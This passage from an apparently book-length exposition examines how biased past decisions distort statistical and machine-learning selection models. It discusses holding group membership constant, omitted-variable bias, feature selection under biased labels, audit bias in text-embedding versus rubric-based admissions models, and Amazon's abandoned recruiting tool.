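The alternative is to keep the group column while fitting and neutralise it afterwards. In the example, with a column M equal to 1 for men and 0 for women, the fitted formula is

predicted Y' = S + 3M.

With sex in the model, the weight on service is now 1, because it comes from comparing women with women and men with men, and within each sex the bonus is the same for everyone. To score applicants, the analyst gives them all the same value of M. A value of 0 adds nothing, 1 adds 3 points to every score, and the average of ½ adds 1.5. The ranking depends only on service, whichever value the analyst uses.

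Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, developed this method for models that set prices or decide eligibility. They wanted to keep features like postcodes and credit scores, which are useful but correlate with race, while removing the part of each weight that came from standing in for race. They illustrate the method with data from an American scheme that uses statistical profiles to direct unemployed people to job-search help. They claim that it eliminates proxy effects and predicts better than banning the contentious features outright.

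Accuracy needs careful interpretation when the labels are biased. The neutralised formula will predict the panel's past scores less well than the full formula because it no longer reproduces the bonus, even though in the example it ranks applicants perfectly on true quality.

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2018), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, recommend the same procedure for yes-or-no classifiers and call it "train then mask". They require a fair classifier to treat two people alike if they differ only in their group. It must also never reverse the order in which the best unrestricted model ranks two members of the same group. The public service example violates this second condition, because when the weight on service falls from 1 to 0.4 and the weight on the test stays at 1, some women with long service rank below other women they should outrank.

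They point out that the procedure also works when the group that suffers discrimination still comes out ahead. If the male advantage is only half a point, women's recorded scores average half a point higher than men's, but they should average a full point higher. A correction that equalised the two groups' averages would take another half-point from women, whereas holding sex constant gives back the half-point they lost.

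St George's could easily have applied the remedy if Franglen had worked out all the points together. The program gave separate points for names and sex, so the school could have removed those and kept the rest. If he had instead left out name and sex before deriving the other points from the old decisions, those points could have included some of the penalty.

An analyst can partly check the premise behind this approach by fitting the model to each group separately. If the bias is a fixed bonus, and each criterion is worth the same for both groups, the two sets of weights should agree apart from sampling error. Different weights suggest that the panel applied its criteria differently to the two groups. Matching weights are less informative, because a panel that undervalued service in everyone would also produce them.

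### What the group coefficient contains

The coefficient on group, 3 in the example, measures the bias only if the model includes every legitimate feature on which the groups differ. Suppose the panel also read recommendation letters, which the analyst hasn't coded, and women's letters deserved one point more on average. The fitted coefficient for men would then be 3 − 1 = 2. If the true bonus for men were one point instead of three, the coefficient would be zero and the panel would look fair. The data determine only the difference between the bonus and the omitted merit, and adding more records won't separate the two.

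The other weights can still be correct. If the quality of the letters is unrelated to service within each sex, the group coefficient absorbs the whole difference and the weight on service is still 1. But the scores will be wrong, because holding sex constant discards the coefficient, including the point that women had earned with their letters. In the admissions experiment by Isley and colleagues, a version of this remedy penalised women unjustly because gender had been a proxy for merit that the other features missed.

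Adding features to a regression can make its estimate of bias less accurate. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to misjudge a disparity: omitting a relevant feature, as with the letters, and including a feature that should not count. Suppose assessors gave 3 points to anyone who had belonged to an all-male club, and most men had. Adding club membership to the model would shrink the coefficient on sex to zero, hiding the discrimination by controlling for the way it was carried out. The analyst must therefore decide which features are legitimate before choosing which to include in an estimate of bias.

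*Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, by McManus and colleagues, shows how much the definition of the group variable matters. Its main analysis covered 5,553 British nationals, of whom 47 per cent got a place. The data included both applicants' own descriptions of their ethnic origin and whether two raters had judged their surnames to be non-European. After allowing for seven other predictors and for ethnic origin, language and family birthplace, the odds of acceptance were 1.68 times lower for applicants with non-European surnames. That would reduce a 50 per cent chance of acceptance to about 37 per cent. Once surname was in the model, the odds ratio for ethnic origin was 0.99, which is almost no difference, although the uncertainty ranged from 0.74 to 1.33.

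Assessors can favour a group only if they can recognise its members, so the useful variable is group membership as the assessors perceived it. An analyst who had included only self-described ethnic origin would have measured the bias imperfectly, and the unmeasured part could have distorted the weights on other features.

Some of McManus and colleagues' other results do not look like a single fixed penalty. The disadvantage varied between medical schools. It was statistically significant at 12 of the 28, and at 15 of the other 16 it was in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance. A model that pools all the schools would give an average penalty that might not fit any of them. McManus and colleagues also traced much of the disadvantage to one criterion, teachers' estimates of A-level grades. The estimates predicted eventual grades equally well for white and non-white applicants,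 but white applicants were more likely to get an offer than non-white applicants with the same estimate. The researchers describe this as giving the estimates less weight for minority applicants, which would be bias in the weights themselves.

*Difficulties with anonymous shortlisting of medical school applications* (Lumb and Vail, 2000) tested at Leeds whether selectors were reacting to names, as McManus and colleagues had inferred. Two admissions tutors each scored 2,047 applications out of 20, one from an ordinary copy and the other from a copy with the name, country of birth and other identifying details blacked out. Applicants with European names averaged a combined 29.2 out of 40. Those with non-European names averaged 27.7 if the tutor with the blacked-out form had recognised their background anyway, and 27.2 if not. Many scores were close to the cut-off, so a gap of 1.5 to 2 points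 affected a large number of applicants.

Hiding the names did not raise these applicants' scores. The comparison is most informative for the 398 applicants whose background the tutor had not recognised, because the blacking-out had worked for them. Their blind and open scores differed no more than those of applicants with European names. Regressing the Leeds scores on type of name gives a penalty of about 2 points for this group, even after allowing for sex, date of application and the choice of tutors, but the experiment suggests that the names did not cause it. Lumb and Vail's regression did not adjust for exam grades, which may explain some of the gap.

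This does not overturn the national result. The Leeds study covered one school, seven years later, and the tutors knew about it, so they may have taken more care than usual. McManus and colleagues had also adjusted for academic record. But Lumb and Vail give another reason for caution about group coefficients. A later national study, of people applying to start in 1996 and 1997, found a larger disadvantage for minority applicants than before, but it had no data on GCSEs, the exams British pupils take at about 16. Medical schools relied heavily on GCSE grades, so some of the apparent increase may reflect differences in those grades between groups.

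### Yes-or-no decisions

The algebra so far assumes that the panel recorded a score. Many institutions keep only the decision, and a fixed bonus on the score does not affect every decision equally. Suppose a school admits everyone who scores at least 60 and gives men 3 extra points. A man whose true quality is 70 would have got in anyway, and a man at 50 is still rejected. The bonus changes the decision only for men at 57 or above but below 60. The bias in the recorded decision therefore depends on quality as well as group, so the premise of the identity fails.

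Analysts usually fit such decisions with logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of admission (the log-odds) as a weighted sum of features. If the bonus adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and the model includes group and every other relevant feature, the remedy works much as before. But leaving group out does more harm than in a linear model, because it also changes the weights on features unrelated to group.

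Suppose each point on a test adds 1 to the log-odds of admission, being a man adds 3, and half the applicants at every test score are men. At the average test score, 82 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women get in. If the analyst ignores sex, each point near that score appears to add only about 0.6 to the log-odds, so the test's estimated weight there is two-fifths too low even though test scores are unrelated to sex. With two such tests, both weights would shrink in the same proportion, so their relative importance would be safer to report than the weights themselves.

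Ghili and colleagues prove that including group when fitting the model, then setting it to the same value for everyone, gives the most accurate classifier that satisfies their two conditions, provided the analyst adjusts the cut-off. The cut-off needs adjusting because treating everyone as a man, or everyone as a woman, changes how many applicants pass. The result also requires the model to be "separable", meaning that the other features combine into one number in the same way for both groups. An ordinary logistic model with a single term for group is separable. If service counts twice as much for women as for men, the model is not separable, and the ranking depends on which sex the analyst assigns to everyone. The proof also assumes that the full model ranks applicants correctly within each group, so the method does not correct any mistake that the panel made about both groups alike.

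In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) took data sets in which each person has a favourable or unfavourable label, and changed a growing share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then fitted models that did not use group membership and tested them on data with unaltered labels. Unlike a fixed bonus, this bias affects the strongest candidates most. If they flip a fifth of the favourable labels, a disadvantaged person with a 90 per cent chance of a favourable label loses 18 percentage points, while one with a 10 per cent chance loses 2.

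The logic of the identity still predicts that the gap between groups should grow most where the features reveal group best, because a model without group can only take points off people whose features suggest they belong to the disadvantaged group. Ceccon and colleagues measured how well the features reveal group with the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The gap in the table is the difference between the groups in how many of the people with a truly favourable label the model identifies. For the two sets of medical images, the "favourable" label is the presence of a disease, since it leads to treatment.

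| Data and group | AUC for predicting group | Gap with no labels flipped | Gap with 20% flipped | Gap with all flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Local crime rate, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
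| Credit risk, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The pattern fits the prediction. The comparison between data sets is only suggestive, because they differ in many other ways. But Ceccon and colleagues also removed the features that most revealed group membership, one at a time, from two of the data sets, and flipping labels then widened the gap less. Flipping can do harm even when the gap is small, because the bias affects everybody when the features barely distinguish the groups. In the employment data, the model also identified fewer people from the advantaged group as more labels were flipped.

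Ceccon and colleagues also tried leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data. When no labels were flipped, this significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight cases. The identity suggests why leaving a group out can be harmless. In records from a single group, everyone gets the same fixed bonus, so it cannot distort the weights. An analyst who fits the model to men alone therefore gets the right weight on service, as long as service is worth the same for women. They report that leaving the group out may even be preferable when a fifth of the labels are flipped, but the evidence for this is weak because most of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

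### When the analyst may not use group

Including group in the model requires a record of each applicant's group and permission to use it, and the law often makes one or both hard to get. American law distinguishes disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule has unequal results, from disparate treatment, where the decision uses a protected characteristic or a stand-in for it. Sharma (2026) writes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that lenders typically try to avoid disparate treatment by building models without protected characteristics. They seldom have a record of a borrower's race and usually estimate it from surname and address.

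The remedy is less effective when the analyst has to estimate each applicant's group. In the public service example with a 3-point advantage, if the analyst's record of sex is wrong for one applicant in ten, at random, the fitted weight on service is about 0.75. That is much better than the 0.4 found with no record of sex, but still a quarter below the true weight.

In the European Union, the obstacle is data protection law. According to IAPP's *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, the General Data Protection Regulation in principle bans the use of data on ethnicity, religion and sexual preference, so an organisation may lack the data it needs to check for discrimination. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems when the data are strictly necessary. The requirement to collect as little personal data as possible is in tension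 with the requirement not to discriminate, because the analyst needs to know people's group to fit the model, even though the finished formula doesn't need it to score anyone.

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, in volume 105 of the *Iowa Law Review*, suggest that legislators could require firms to collect data on protected characteristics and to use models that isolate the predictive power of the other variables. One way to do this is to include group membership when fitting the model and then hold it constant when making predictions.

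A different legal test is whether a suspect variable improves accuracy. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) considers an employer whose model includes applicants' names. If the model is just as accurate without them, the employer can meet its business needs in a less discriminatory way by leaving them out. The test works if the label is a sound measure of performance. But if it is a past decision that gave men 3 extra points, names will improve accuracy because they help the model reproduce those points, and the employer could then present the old discrimination as a business need.

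Isley and colleagues think that a deployed model of US university admissions probably cannot include gender or other demographic features after the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, so they left these features out of their own models. An analyst in that position has to limit the effect of past bias through the choice of the remaining features.

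## Leaving out features that reveal group membership

An analyst who may not use group membership still has to choose among the other features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the label is biased, adding a feature can make predictions of true quality, Y, worse even though it improves predictions of the recorded decision, Y'. The usual advice is to keep every feature (the kitchen-sink approach), on the assumption that a useful feature improves the predictions and a useless one gets a weight near zero and does no harm.

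### When an extra feature does harm

Suppose a model already uses the features X, and the analyst is considering an extra feature or group of features, Z. Fitting Y' to X alone gives a simple model, and fitting it to X and Z together gives a complex one. The theorem compares their mean squared errors as predictions of Y:

complex model's error − simple model's error = D − 2C.

D is how much adding Z reduces the squared error in predicting Y'. C is the average covariance between the complex model's predictions and Y among applicants with the same X.

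With enough data, D is never negative, because an extra feature cannot make the predictions of Y' worse. In this formula, though, a larger D counts against the complex model. Adding Z spreads out the predictions for applicants with the same X, and the extra spread only adds error unless it follows true quality. C measures whether it does. If C is zero or negative, the simple model predicts Y at least as well as the complex one.

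A corollary gives an easier test for a single feature that enters the model linearly. Leaving the feature out improves predictions of Y if, among applicants with the same X, it correlates with Y' but either has no correlation with Y or correlates with Y in the opposite direction. The name of a women's college might be an example. Once a model has grades, work experience and everything else that matters, the name may add no information about merit, even if a biased panel marked the college's graduates down.

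Opposite signs are sufficient for dropping a feature, but not necessary. Suppose the fitted weight on Z is c, and fitting the same model to true quality would give c*. Then D − 2C equals c(c − 2c*) times the average variance of Z among applicants with the same X. Including the feature therefore makes predictions worse if its weight has the wrong sign or is more than twice as large as it should be. If the weight has the right sign but is too small, the feature still improves predictions. In the public service example, a 3-point male advantage cut the weight on service from 1 to 0.4, so dropping service would make predictions worse, even though it helps to reveal an applicant's sex.

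Ceccon and colleagues note that policymakers may expect practitioners to find and remove features that strongly reveal group membership. The theorem's criterion instead depends on how each feature relates to true quality. If the label contains only random error unrelated to the features, there is no reason to remove any of them. The preprint of the paper, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), proves that in this case extra features cannot make predictions of Y worse.

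### Arrests and health care

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain the theorem with an example from American criminal courts, where judges often use a risk score to decide whether to detain someone after an arrest. The score should estimate the risk of a new crime, but its designers have data only on new arrests. Arrests depend both on what people do and on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood.

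Suppose that where people live has no effect on how much crime they commit. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from a heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes than the one from a lightly policed neighbourhood, because it takes fewer crimes to build up the same record under heavy policing. That person is therefore less likely to commit another crime but more likely to be arrested again, so the model should leave the neighbourhood out.

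The preprint also includes an artificial version in which every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An extra unit of policing or criminal behaviour adds 0.4 to arrests. When neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4. In this case, the preprint's formulas give a model of future arrests with a weight of 0.08 on past arrests and 0.37 on neighbourhood. If the analyst could fit the model to future behaviour instead, the weights would be 0.19 on past arrests and −0.08 on neighbourhood.

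The result changes if people in heavily policed neighbourhoods really commit more crime. The correlations have opposite signs only if each unit of policing is associated with less than about 0.09 extra units of criminal behaviour. But leaving neighbourhood out still gives better predictions of behaviour until that figure reaches about 0.38, at which point the fitted weight is twice the correct one.

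An analyst can calculate from the records how neighbourhood correlates with arrests, given the other features. Its correlation with crime is unknown, because nobody has a record of unreported crimes. In admissions, the correlation between a feature and merit is likewise unknown. An institution therefore can't use the theorem to decide which features to drop without an assumption about how the past decisions came about.

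Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show how the best choice of features depends on that assumption, using records of 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They had data on later arrests but had to simulate later crimes. Their simple model used age and past arrests, and the complex one also used whether the arrest was in a heavily policed district. The simple model predicted crime better when they assumed that people arrested in those districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The complex model did better when they assumed that these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. They recommend trying a range of assumptions when the true label is impossible to obtain. If it is obtainable but expensive, they suggest collecting it for a small sample to compare sets of features.

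Their health-care case is stronger evidence because it includes a more direct measure of need. It uses data on the algorithm described earlier, which predicted patients' spending to decide who needed extra care. The public data are synthetic but approximately preserve the relationships in the original records. The complex model had 150 predictors, including past spending, age, sex and race. The simple model had 128, all measuring current health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained both to predict future spending, then counted how many of the top-ranked patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The simple model's top-ranked patients included more of these chronically ill patients, and more Black patients, however many places the care programme had.

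### Rubric features and text embeddings

An application full of essays and letters has too many possible features to check each one this way. Isley and colleagues instead start with an empty list and add only the features that experts consider relevant. These rubric features include a candidate's grade in microeconomics and the strength of a referee's endorsement.

They compare these with text embeddings, a common way to give documents to a statistical model. A language model turns each document into a long list of numbers, so that documents with similar content get similar lists. No single number has a meaning that anyone can state, but together the numbers preserve much of the text's content, including clues to the applicant's sex.

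The 1,112 applications came from the 2025–2026 admissions round. Each contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and short essays, and admissions officers had scored it from 4 to 20, with most scores between 10 and 17. Isley and colleagues used an OpenAI model to turn each of the four kinds of document into a text embedding of 250 numbers, about 1,000 in all, and also included some structured data.

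To build the rubric, the researchers listed the information that the officers' scoring guide referred to. They also watched the officers at work, and when a preliminary model's scores differed greatly from the officers' judgements, they looked for relevant information missing from their list. The final list had 396 features: 335 from transcripts, 39 from letters, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. A language model, GPT-5 mini, read the documents and recorded a value for each feature.

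Isley and colleagues treated the officers' scores as true quality and added a male advantage, varying the average gap it created between equally good men and women from 0 to 5 points. They fitted ridge regressions to the altered scores, ranked applicants left out of the fitting, and admitted the top 20 per cent. Then they compared the admitted applicants' original scores.

They also measured audit bias, the average change in a model's score when only the signals of group membership change. The idea comes from experiments on employers. In one of the first, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out job applications that were identical except for the name, and applicants called Lakisha or Jamal received fewer callbacks than those called Emily or Greg. Isley and colleagues had a language model make a male and a female version of each file by changing names, pronouns, titles, family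 words such as "son", gendered job titles, and memberships of groups such as fraternities. Audit bias is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

With text embeddings, switching from the female to the male version raised the model's estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 91 percentage points on average. The group-advantage identity therefore implies that nearly all of the injected advantage will appear as audit bias, and the measured bias broadly followed that prediction. As the male advantage grew, the share of women in the admitted class fell almost to zero. The class's average original score also fell, because lower-scoring men replaced higher-scoring women.

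Models that used rubric features kept audit bias close to zero at every level of male advantage. They also admitted the classes with the best gender balance and the highest original scores. The table shows how well each set of features predicts gender, and what this implies when the gap is 5 points.

| Features | AUC for predicting gender | Variation in gender explained | Average penalty for women that remains | Audit bias |
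|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 0.996 | about 78% | about 3.9 points | about 3.9 points |
| Text embeddings after redaction | 0.813 | about 28% | about 1.4 points | 0 by construction |
| Rubric features | 0.617 | about 4% | about 0.2 points | close to 0 |

Isley and colleagues measured the AUCs. The next two columns are rough calculations from the previous section's rule that the remaining penalty is the advantage multiplied by the share of variation in group membership that the features explain. These calculations assume equal numbers of men and women, and predictions of gender that follow a bell curve within each sex. The audit bias for text embeddings comes from the identity.

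The theorem also explains why adding text embeddings to the rubric made the results worse. The officers based their scores almost entirely on information in the rubric, so among applicants with the same rubric features, the embeddings should have almost no correlation with the original score. C is then about zero, and nothing offsets the loss D. As expected, adding embeddings made predictions of the biased scores more accurate and predictions of the original scores less accurate. An institution with only the biased scores would have chosen the worse model because it predicted those scores better.

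Isley and colleagues found similar results with lasso regression, random forests and a different embedding model, and when they favoured white applicants instead of men. The classes admitted with the rubric were competitive on previous grades and GRE scores, but not always the best.

### Redaction, orthogonalisation and averaging

Isley and colleagues compared the rubric with three ways of removing gender from text embeddings. One was redaction, which replaces names with a placeholder and words like "he" and "she" with "they" before the text is embedded. This makes the male and female versions of a file identical, which guarantees zero audit bias. But real men's and women's files still differ in other ways, and a model could predict gender from the redacted text with an AUC of 0.813. A scoring model could therefore still give extra points to applicants whose files resembled men's.

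Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, found the same problem in 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. They matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar experience, education and skills. Even after they removed names, gendered words and hobbies, a simple model based on word counts predicted gender with an AUC of 0.75, and a neural network reached 0.82. The most revealing words included "scout" and "forklift" for men, and "ballet" and "Wellesley" (a women's college) for women. A standard method for removing gender from word embeddings reduced the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.67.

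The researchers then deleted the words the network relied on most. Deleting 10,000 words lowered the AUC to 0.72, and deleting 40,000 lowered it to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. These figures may overstate how well this hid group membership, because the researchers did not retrain the network after each deletion, and a retrained network might have found other clues in the remaining words.

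Parasurama and Sedoc report that they could reduce the AUC to about 0.7 before their résumé-screening model performed worse. But they measured performance by how well the model predicted which applicants had received callbacks. If recruiters had favoured men, some of the accuracy lost after that point could have come from reproducing that favouritism.

Orthogonalisation adjusts the numbers in an embedding until none of them is correlated with gender. The group-advantage identity implies that a linear model fitted to these features will not learn any of a fixed bonus given to men, but it will also give men and women the same average score, even if their true quality differs. In the public service example, women's true quality is one point higher on average, a difference the adjustment would remove. If the features become fully independent of gender, the share of women among those admitted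 must equal their share among applicants.

In the admissions experiment, orthogonalisation produced classes with lower original scores than the rubric did. It also left a moderate audit bias, because features can be uncorrelated with gender across all applicants and still change when someone edits one applicant's file. Isley and colleagues say the method might also count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

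Averaging, which they call marginalisation, means scoring both the male and the female version of each file and taking a weighted average. It resembles the remedy of holding group constant and also guarantees zero audit bias. Its weakness was visible even before they had added any male advantage, when the text-embedding model scored male versions 0.64 points lower than female ones, with a margin of error of 0.56.

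The officers do not seem to have caused this difference. Among applicants with the same rubric features, men's original scores were 0.17 points higher than women's (95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some of what the officers valued, such as aspects of past academic performance, and that signs of being a woman partly stood in for it. Averaging removed the credit given for these signs without supplying the missing information. As a result, the class selected this way had substantially fewer women than the rubric's class and was much less academically prepared.

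### Audit bias when the labels are fair

Isley and colleagues' Proposition 3 states the general point for linear models. Take a model fitted to true quality, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the average changes in the features when a file switches from its female to its male version. Then

audit bias = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + …

A feature contributes to audit bias if it changes with the applicant's apparent gender and has a nonzero weight. That weight can arise without prejudice, through omitted-variable bias, when the feature is correlated with something relevant that is missing from the model.

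For example, suppose true quality depends only on public service, and women score one point higher on it than men on average. The analyst has not recorded service, and the model's only feature is whether an applicant's referees write "she". A model fitted to perfectly fair scores gives "she" a weight of 1. Changing "she" to "he" lowers an applicant's predicted score by one point, so the audit finds a bias against men.

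If the panel also gave every man a one-point bonus, the two effects would cancel, as they did with the uncoded letters in the previous section. The weight on "she" would be zero and the audit would show no bias. Auditing the model therefore can't distinguish biased decisions from missing information. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, the text-embedding model's audit bias would be zero if the injected gap between men and women were about 0.7 points.

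### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of a hiring model that penalised women can be explained either way. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources, describes software that Amazon began building in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of past candidates' résumés, most of them from men.

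By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system did not treat men and women alike for technical jobs. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but could not rule out that they would sort candidates unfairly in some other way. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

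The usual explanation is label bias, meaning that Amazon had favoured men and the models reproduced that preference. Parasurama and Sedoc give this explanation, as did Isley and colleagues in the first version of their paper (May 2026). Their revised version, which added Proposition 3, offers omitted-variable bias as an alternative. If the résumé terms didn't capture some job-relevant quality that was more common among the men in the data, a word such as "women's" could get a negative weight even if every past decision had been fair.

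Dastin's report gives some support to this alternative. The models gave little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as writing code. They also often recommended unqualified people, and the results were almost random. When a model captures so little about ability, group proxies can stand in for much of what it misses. But the explanation also requires that the missing qualities favoured men, which this evidence doesn't show.

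The report also doesn't specify what the models were predicting, only that they learned from patterns in the résumés Amazon had received. If they scored résumés higher for resembling the typical past one, any term that was rare among men would have counted against an applicant, regardless of what recruiters had decided. But the large number of men alone would not explain the penalty if the models learned to separate successful applicants from rejected ones.

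Choosing between the explanations would require the original records and better measures of the applicants' skills. If adding those measures to the model removed the penalty on "women's", missing information would be the more likely cause. If the penalty remained, bias in the decisions would be more plausible, though the model could still be missing some other relevant quality.

### What the rubric method assumes

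A rubric protects against this problem only if it covers everything relevant. Isley and colleagues tested incomplete rubrics by fitting models to random subsets of the rubric's features, starting with a tenth of them. Audit bias stayed near zero at every subset size, but the admitted class improved as the number of features grew. They could not have learned from an audit that important criteria were missing. Their full rubric had an unusual advantage because the officers had used the same guide to produce the scores. An employer whose managers have never written down what they look for would find it harder to make a complete list.

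The experts who choose the features may also be biased. Isley and colleagues revised their rubric when it failed to reproduce officers' judgements. This is a sensible way to find missing criteria if the judgements are fair, but if they are biased, it could add features that mainly reproduce the bias. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the researchers injected the male advantage only after building the rubric from the officers' real practice.

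Another assumption is that the language model fills in the rubric the same way for men and women. When Isley and colleagues ran the model on the male and female versions of each file, most features hardly changed on average, but some showed detectable differences. They did not repeat the test with a second language model.

Language models can be less even-handed when they make broader judgements. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked for salary estimates. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten cases, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. Part of the gap came from wording, since the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic".

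In a smaller test with four models and identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three models acting as the recruiter, but of only one acting as the expert. The direction of bias also varies between studies. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and rated women higher.

Estimating a salary involves much more judgement than recording a calculus grade. Of the 396 rubric features, 335 came from transcripts, which the language model read without names or pronouns. Group membership could more easily influence the 39 features from letters, especially ratings such as the strength of an endorsement.

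A language model can also be even-handed but inaccurate. In a companion study, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) had a language model grade application essays on seven qualities, then weighted the grades to match admissions officers' ratings as closely as possible. The correlation was 0.70, so the grades accounted for about half of the variation in the officers' ratings. Some of the rest must come from inconsistency among the officers, but some may come from qualities the grades missed.

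The experiment's measure of success also depends on the original scores being fair. If the officers had undervalued some applicants, a model that ranked those applicants correctly would appear to admit a weaker class. The gender gap that remains after adjusting for the rubric is small, but this is evidence of fairness only if the rubric is complete and legitimate. Isley and colleagues repeated the experiment with first-year grades in place of officers' scores, and rubric features again did better than text embeddings.

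The companion study describes a way officers' scores can depart from merit. Isley and colleagues analysed 7,462 applications to a public policy master's programme. In 2025, 69 per cent of international applicants submitted at least one essay that detection software flagged as mainly AI-written, compared with 39 per cent of domestic applicants. Officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after adjustment for essay quality and the software's classification. But nearly a third of the essays they suspected were not flagged by the software.

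The programme had forbidden applicants to use AI, so it may be legitimate to penalise those who did, but it is not legitimate to mark down people who wrote their own essays. The companion study's results do not show that the 1,112 scores in the main experiment were biased, and the programme it examined overhauled its admissions process after seeing them. But a rubric based on the scoring guide would not reveal such a marking habit unless someone thought to look for it.

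Even if all these assumptions hold, near-zero audit bias does not show that the weights are right. The audit changes an applicant's pronouns but not the years of public service in the file, so it gives the same result whether the weight on service is correct, too small or negative. The rubric features still predict gender slightly better than guessing, so a male advantage can distort the weights on criteria where men and women differ, as Isley and colleagues acknowledge. When they injected an advantage for certain university majors instead of for men, audit bias stayed near zero while the quality of the admitted class fell. Dawes's random weights also succeeded, so a strong class does not prove that the weights are correct either.

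## When the past weighed the criteria wrongly

In most of their admissions experiments, Isley and colleagues injected a bonus for a group that the rubric did not record, but in their test with university majors, the rubric recorded the favoured feature. They raised the scores of applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering and lowered everyone else's, creating a gap of up to 5 points between equally good applicants. Most people with the favoured majors were men, so the bonus helped men on average even though it took no account of sex.

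### A bonus for the wrong feature

The rubric model's audit bias stayed near zero while the quality of its admitted class fell. It still admitted a larger share of women than the text-embedding model did, but when the bonus was large enough, its class had lower original scores than the text-embedding model's.

The rubric did well against a male advantage because its features barely reveal gender, but it did badly here because they record majors exactly, so the whole bonus goes into the weights on majors. Text embeddings presumably record majors less exactly and pick up less of the bonus. Isley and colleagues also exempted the three favoured majors from ridge regression's penalty on large weights. Without that exemption, the rubric model would have learned a slightly smaller bonus, and the class would probably have been a little better.

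The checks described so far would all miss this bias. Suppose half the men and 30 per cent of the women at a school have a favoured major, such as economics. A 5-point bonus for these majors then gives men an average advantage of 1 point. A woman with an economics degree gets the same 5 points as a man with one, so once the model includes majors, the coefficient on sex is zero. Fitting the model to men and women separately produces the same inflated weight on the major for both. An audit that changes only the name on a file would find no difference either, because the degree stays the same.

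Dropping the majors from the model might not help either. Economics majors have taken a lot of microeconomics and calculus, and the rubric records grades in both. Without the majors, the weights on those courses would absorb much of the bonus.

Someone still has to judge whether the weight makes sense. A public policy programme has good reason to value quantitative training, but if the model already includes grades in the relevant courses, a large additional weight on the major needs some other justification, which admissions officers should be able to give.

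### The same grade, different credit

Assessors can also give one group more credit than another for the same credential. Suppose a panel scores applicants on an exam marked from 0 to 10, and each extra mark adds 1.0 point to a man's score but 0.4 to a woman's. Men and women have the same average mark, and the panel scores them equally at that mark. If half the applicants are women and marks vary equally within each sex, a model fitted to everyone gives marks a weight of 0.7, which the panel didn't use for anyone.

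The pooled weight also depends on who applies. If 80 per cent of the applicants were men, it would be 0.88, even if the panel behaved as before.

An analyst who looks only at averages will miss this bias. Compared with men who have the same grades, a woman whose grade is three points above average scores 1.8 points lower, and a woman whose grade is three points below average scores 1.8 points higher. These differences cancel, so the coefficient on sex is zero. A school that admits only its highest scorers would still turn away many of the women with the best grades.

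Fitting the model separately to men and women recovers the grade weights of 1.0 and 0.4, but the school still has to decide which weight to use. Suppose each year of work adds half a point in both models. One applicant has a grade of 8 and two years of work, and another has a grade of 6 and five years. With a weight of 1.0 on grades, the first applicant wins 9 to 8.5. With 0.4, the second wins 4.9 to 4.2. With the pooled weight of 0.7, the second wins 6.7 to 6.6.

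The panel may have judged men's grades correctly and undervalued women's, in which case the school should use 1.0 for everyone. It may equally have judged women's grades correctly and overvalued men's, in which case the school should use the women's weight for everyone. It may also have made both mistakes. Or both weights may be accurate, for instance if many of the women came from schools whose marks were a poor guide to ability. McManus and colleagues had evidence against this last explanation at medical schools, but it came from applicants' eventual A-level grades, not from the admission decisions.

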